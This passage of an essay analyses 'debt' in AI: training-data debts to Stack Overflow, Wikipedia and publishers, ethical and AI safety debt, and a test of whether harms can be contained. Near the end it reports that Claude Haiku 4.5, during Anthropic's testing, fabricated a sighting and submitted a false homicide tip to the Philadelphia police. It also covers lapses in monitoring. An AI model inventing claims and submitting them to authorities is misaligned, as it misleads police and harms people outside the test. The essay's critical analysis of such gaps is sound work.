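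Licensing training data avoids a lawsuit but does not necessarily help the resource the data comes from. In 2024, OpenAI made a deal with the company that owns Stack Overflow, not with the volunteers who had written the answers, to use the site's content in its models. The number of questions on the site fell by 73 percent between 2024 and 2025. Agarwal and Sen argue that licence fees may replace some of news publishers' advertising income, but not the subscribers and reader data that come with visits. Small publishers mostly cannot bargain for a fee as large ones can.

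Wikimedia Enterprise comes closer to repayment. Wikipedia's text stays free, but companies pay the Wikimedia Foundation, which maintains the site, for fast and reliable access to it. Henner wants to expand this service. That would bring in money, but Henner worries most about a shortage of new volunteers.

### The case that nobody owes anything

Training a model on a novel doesn't take the novel away from anyone. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or style, so a person may read a thousand books and write a competing one without owing anybody. Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competition to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Contributors to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow published under licences that allow commercial reuse, with conditions such as giving credit. The public also benefits a great deal from AI models, and programmers evidently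 prefer to get answers from them. New products often take customers from old ones without their makers owing a debt, as when cars replaced carriages.

This argument is persuasive about what a company owes the author of a book it has bought, but less so about sources that people have to maintain. Cars did not need the carriage trade to continue, whereas an AI search engine needs people to keep reporting the news it summarises. The case for a debt depends on that continuing work, and it would be just as strong if every court declared training lawful.

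### Schneier's remedies

Schneier proposed broader reforms in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security. The essay treats the taking of content and revenue from publishers as a problem of incentives and does not mention debt. Its remedies include making companies pay AI's energy and environmental costs, taxing and redistributing their profits, and strongly enforcing antitrust law.

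Charging companies for energy and pollution is the standard way to correct an externality, but it does not help an encyclopedia that is short of editors. A tax could fund the upkeep of shared sources without requiring governments to work out whose text contributed what to a model. However, governments would have to choose to spend the money that way, and a press that depends on public funds may find it harder to hold the government to account.

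Antitrust enforcement addresses the 2024 complaint about monopolies most directly, because publishers who depend on Google for readers cannot easily refuse it their content. Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt this would be enough, since an AI Overview reduces visits to every site on the page, including those that opted out. More competition would not solve that problem either, because a reader who gets the answer from a small company's chatbot has no more reason to visit the source than one who gets it from Google.

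The same limit applies to Apertus, the model that Schneier's essay presents as the best alternative. Swiss public institutions built it on public computers, using only data licensed for use with AI. It is good evidence that developers can train a model without taking text against its owners' wishes, but Wikipedia's owners already give permission, and their problem is that fewer people visit the site.

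### Borrowing from the sources

AI companies are the main borrowers because they use the sources without paying for most of the upkeep, and governments have let them. People who take quick answers from AI also borrow a little. These users save time and the companies earn revenue, so the loan has a kind of benefit that the 2024 essay leaves out.

The cost of repair is unknown for news, but one can guess at its scale for Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation spends roughly $200 million a year, so a sum the size of Anthropic's settlement would cover its spending for about seven years, though not the volunteers' work, which has never been in the budget. Publishers are losing visits, and programmers with unusual problems are stuck when nobody has written down the solution. Wikipedia's readers have been almost unaffected so far. AI companies will also suffer if their models run short of reliable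 new facts, which gives them a reason to look after the sources, though each would prefer that a competitor did it.

Wikipedia and the publishers that have survived can still be repaid. Agarwal and Sen suggest making links to sources much more prominent, which would be easy to try. Society may be able to cancel the debt to Stack Overflow if AI tools turn out to work without new questions on the site.

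## Safety and ethics work that AI developers put off

AI companies can also run up a debt by rushing to release a system before they have dealt with the harm it may do. Córdova and Schneier say little about this, so the argument comes mainly from other authors.

### Ethical debt

Casey Fiesler and Natalie Garrett of the University of Colorado Boulder wrote about "ethical debt" in *Wired* in 2020. A company incurs this debt when it releases a technology without considering the possible social harms, assuming it can fix them later. Fiesler returned to the idea in *The Conversation* in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. She quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive wrote that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

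The definition is slightly inconsistent, because nobody can plan to fix a harm they have not thought of. The company instead puts off looking for harms, which takes a fairly definite amount of time, such as a few weeks of review before launch.

Fiesler's main point in 2023 was that the people who incur ethical debt are rarely the ones who suffer its consequences. Wyatt Software's programmers had a reason to rewrite immature code, since it slowed their own work. A company loses no time when its image generator produces a degrading picture of a stranger. It may lose some reputation, or a lawsuit, but the pressure to fix the problem is much weaker. The harm is close to what economists call an externality.

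Software researchers have since taken up the term "ethical debt". In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and sorted the debts they found into 31 types. They list ethical debt among the types that make a system less trustworthy if left unmanaged. Of the 34 guidelines they collected for managing such debts, 26 concern security and only 8 concern safety. They searched academic databases and gave priority to leading journals and conferences, so their review would have left out magazine articles like Fiesler and Garrett's.

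"Fairness debt" is a narrower concept that covers the long-term consequences of development decisions that may lead to discrimination, such as a credit-scoring model that puts poorer applicants at a disadvantage. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, looked for early warning signs of it. They gathered the views of 25 professionals on four projects at one company based in Brazil, including a sign-language translator and a robot that applies lipstick for people with motor or visual impairments. They identified six signs: oversimplified context, unbalanced data, inadequate metrics, ad hoc testing, inattention to differences between individuals, and teams whose members are too alike. Practitioners recognise these signs, but the study did not test whether projects that show them later lead to unfair treatment.

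### AI safety debt

Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, use the metaphor in a way that is closer to its original meaning in software. They define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety measures a system has and those it needs. They think this debt is growing rapidly in the most advanced systems because developers racing to add capabilities often choose safety measures that will not work on later models, which will be more capable and less transparent. For example, having people check a sample of a model's answers becomes less reliable as the answers get longer and more technical.

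The safety and ethics work a system needs depends on what its developer claims about it. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot in 30 languages and claims that it refuses to help with fraud, but has tested this only in English. The principal is the cost of testing and retraining the chatbot in the other 29 languages. The interest is the work of dealing with failures one at a time as users report them. The debt also creates an *exposure*, which is the probability of harm while the developer holds the debt, multiplied by the size of that harm. A 2 percent chance in a year of a fraud that would cost its victims $5 million is an exposure of $100,000 for that year. The exposure can be large even when there is no interest because nothing has gone wrong yet.

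If the gap is measured against the developer's claims, the developer could close it by dropping the claim about fraud, without reducing the exposure. Selling the chatbot only in English would reduce both the gap and the exposure.

Some continuing safety work is a normal part of running an AI system rather than interest on a debt. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. An agent may do different things when given the same instruction twice, so even a well-built one needs monitoring, retries and human review, a recurring cost that the paper calls a "stochastic tax". "Agentic technical debt" accumulates when teams patch together an agent's instructions, tools and controls faster than they can validate them. For example, a team might keep adding instructions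 such as "be polite" and "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit them. This debt raises the tax, but some tax would remain without it, so a company that spends heavily on monitoring does not necessarily have much debt.

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why AI safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt:

- Capabilities and uses change unpredictably, so a safety measure can become inadequate although nobody has touched it.
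- Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem.
- The harm falls largely on third parties.
- Adversaries, and AI systems themselves, may actively exploit a gap.

Even a flaw in a neglected part of the system can do harm, because an adversary may look for neglected parts to exploit.

The open scientific problems are harder to fit to the debt metaphor. Fowler's programmer knew that the clean-up would take five days. If nobody knows how to close a gap, nobody can estimate the principal, and it is doubtful whether the developer has put off a repair at all. The developer could still have withheld the system or restricted what it could do, and did gain something by not waiting, but that is closer to taking a risk than to taking out a loan.

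Wallich and Douglas propose a register of "debt cards". Each card links a safety claim to the evidence for it and to what the organisation has decided to do. The chatbot's card would list the claim about fraud, the tests in English, and the decision to sell in other languages anyway. Managers could then add up gaps that only individual teams had known about, and ask in advance how soon each piece of evidence will be out of date. A company with such a register could not easily say afterwards that nobody had thought of the problem. But its lawyers may prefer vague cards, because a written list of known gaps would help anyone suing the company.

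### Whether anyone can stop the harm in time

The card includes a test of whether a harm is containable. It is containable only if it takes longer to occur than the developer needs to detect and mitigate it:

time to harm > time to detect + time to mitigate.

Wallich and Douglas use a chatbot and a tool-using agent as examples, and some invented figures show how the two can differ. Suppose a company's monitoring takes six hours to detect a fault and its engineers need another two to correct it. A chatbot that gives someone wrong advice about a tax return does no harm until that person files the return, perhaps two days later, so the company has time to send a correction. An agent with access to the person's accounts could file the return itself within a minute, and the same monitoring and correction would then come nearly eight hours too late.

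Developers can therefore pass the test either by detecting harm faster or by slowing it down. Hydari and colleagues suggest a traffic-light rule that would slow it down. Under this rule, an agent may sort support tickets on its own, since mistakes there are minor and reversible. It may schedule payments only within fixed limits. It may change a company's main database only after a person approves, which delays the change by as long as the review takes.

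A slow harm can also fail the test. A biased lending model may harm applicants over several years, but each rejected applicant sees only one decision, and the lender may take even longer to notice the pattern.

### Alternatives to keeping a register

Wallich and Douglas also answer several objections, including the view that better evaluations will solve the problem. Better tests would close some gaps, but a test result describes one version of a system under the conditions of the test. Somebody still has to record what the test left out and notice when the result no longer applies.

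Liability and insurance are a more serious alternative because they would make the developer pay for the harm. A company that bore its full expected cost would have much the same reason to repay its debt as Wyatt Software did, with or without a register. This works where victims can tell what harmed them and the company can afford to compensate them, which may not be true of the largest harms. Insurers can also hardly price a gap that nobody has written down, so they might well be the first to ask for the cards.

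Developers could also reasonably consider leaving this work to future AI, which may do it far more cheaply. Suppose a repair costs 12 today and will cost 2 in a year, so that waiting saves 10. That saving has to be weighed against the exposure, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. If there is a 1 percent chance of a harm of 300 during that year, the exposure is 3 and waiting is the better choice. If the chance is 5 percent, the exposure is 15, which is more than waiting saves. Hardly anyone knows which percentage is closer to the truth for a given system. The plan also relies on AI to fix AI's safety problems, and developers have not yet established that they can trust it with that job.

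### The false tip in Philadelphia

During one of Anthropic's own automated tests on July 18, 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public.

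According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

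Anthropic took more than two months to find out that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The company told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had passed it on for investigation.

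Anthropic's safeguards fail the card's test under either of two definitions of the harm. If the harm is false information entering a police system, it occurred when the model submitted the form, and later monitoring could not have contained it. If the harm is detectives wasting time on a false lead, it might have taken days or weeks to occur, but detection took even longer. The police website's spam marking, which Anthropic did not control, kept the tip from detectives.

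Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of behaviour that had "minimal real-world impact" in the cases identified so far. That seems fair for this tip, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This ended the exposure at once, but Anthropic still owes the principal of the debt, which is better monitoring. Until it has that monitoring, it will presumably have to accept less realistic tests.

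The incident is weak evidence about hasty deployment, since Anthropic was not deploying anything. It is also unclear whether anyone at the company knew of the gap and decided to leave it. Someone had evidently thought about what the model must not do and missed one item, which looks more like an ordinary mistake than a debt taken on deliberately. But the mistake affected people who had no part in the test and did not know it was happening.

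### Adding outsiders to the sum

The earlier comparison of a quick build (4, plus 12 for repairs after a success) with a careful one (10) left out harm to people outside the firm. With a 0.3 chance of success, the quick build costs its maker on average

4 + 12 × 0.3 = 7.6,

which is 2.4 less than the careful one. Now suppose that the quick build also does outsiders an unavoidable harm of 5, whether or not the product succeeds. The total cost rises to 12.6, and the careful build is cheaper. The maker still pays only 7.6, however, and still has every reason to build quickly. This is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate for any real system.

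Abandoning a failed product no longer cancels the whole debt either. In the earlier example of four products, one of which succeeds, if each product causes a harm of 5, the total cost of building quickly rises from 28 to 48, which is more than the 40 for building carefully.

Liability would change the maker's decision if the maker expected to pay for more than 2.4 of the 5 in harm, or 48 percent. A company that expects most victims never to sue would not change its decision. But outsiders may benefit from having a product sooner. If that were worth 3 to them, the net cost of the quick build would be 9.6, and it would be the better choice. People who describe early release as a debt do not always count this benefit.

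In a working paper, Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari make a related distinction between "strategic" and "toxic" shortcuts. A strategic shortcut has a cost only if the venture succeeds, while a toxic one has a cost for as long as the firm holds it, whatever happens to the venture. A firm can tell which it has by asking whether any of the cost would still have arisen if the venture failed tomorrow. Software that can serve only one customer is a strategic debt, because nobody has to rebuild it if the product fails. A live database without a backup is a toxic one. They argue that a toxic shortcut is never preferable to the same shortcut without the hazard, however uncertain the firm is about its product.

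The harm of 5 is toxic by this test. But the test is based on when a harm occurs, not who suffers it. A firm that loses its own data has a toxic debt even if nobody else suffers. Some harms to outsiders arise only when a product succeeds, as when a chatbot becomes popular enough to change how a whole country gets its news. These would not count as toxic, because the venture's failure would have prevented them. Much of what Córdova and Schneier complain about is of this kind, since social networks could not have damaged the news industry without attracting users.

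### What developers owe

The borrowers are easier to identify here than in Córdova and Schneier's essay, where society carries the debt. They are the companies that release a system, or test it on the live internet, before their safeguards are ready. Doing so gains them time, which brings revenue and a lead over competitors. A company that repaid its debt while its competitors did not would lose some of that advantage.

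Repairs take anywhere from a few weeks of review to an unknown amount of research. In the meantime, the companies pay for patches and extra monitoring, while other people face most of the risk, often with no way of knowing it. The Philadelphia police found out only because Anthropic told them.

A developer can repay the debt if it knows how to fix the underlying problem. If it doesn't, it can still keep the risk from growing by withdrawing the system or cutting off its access to other people's websites and accounts. This doesn't help people the system has already harmed, and a company can't do it once it has published its model for anyone to download.
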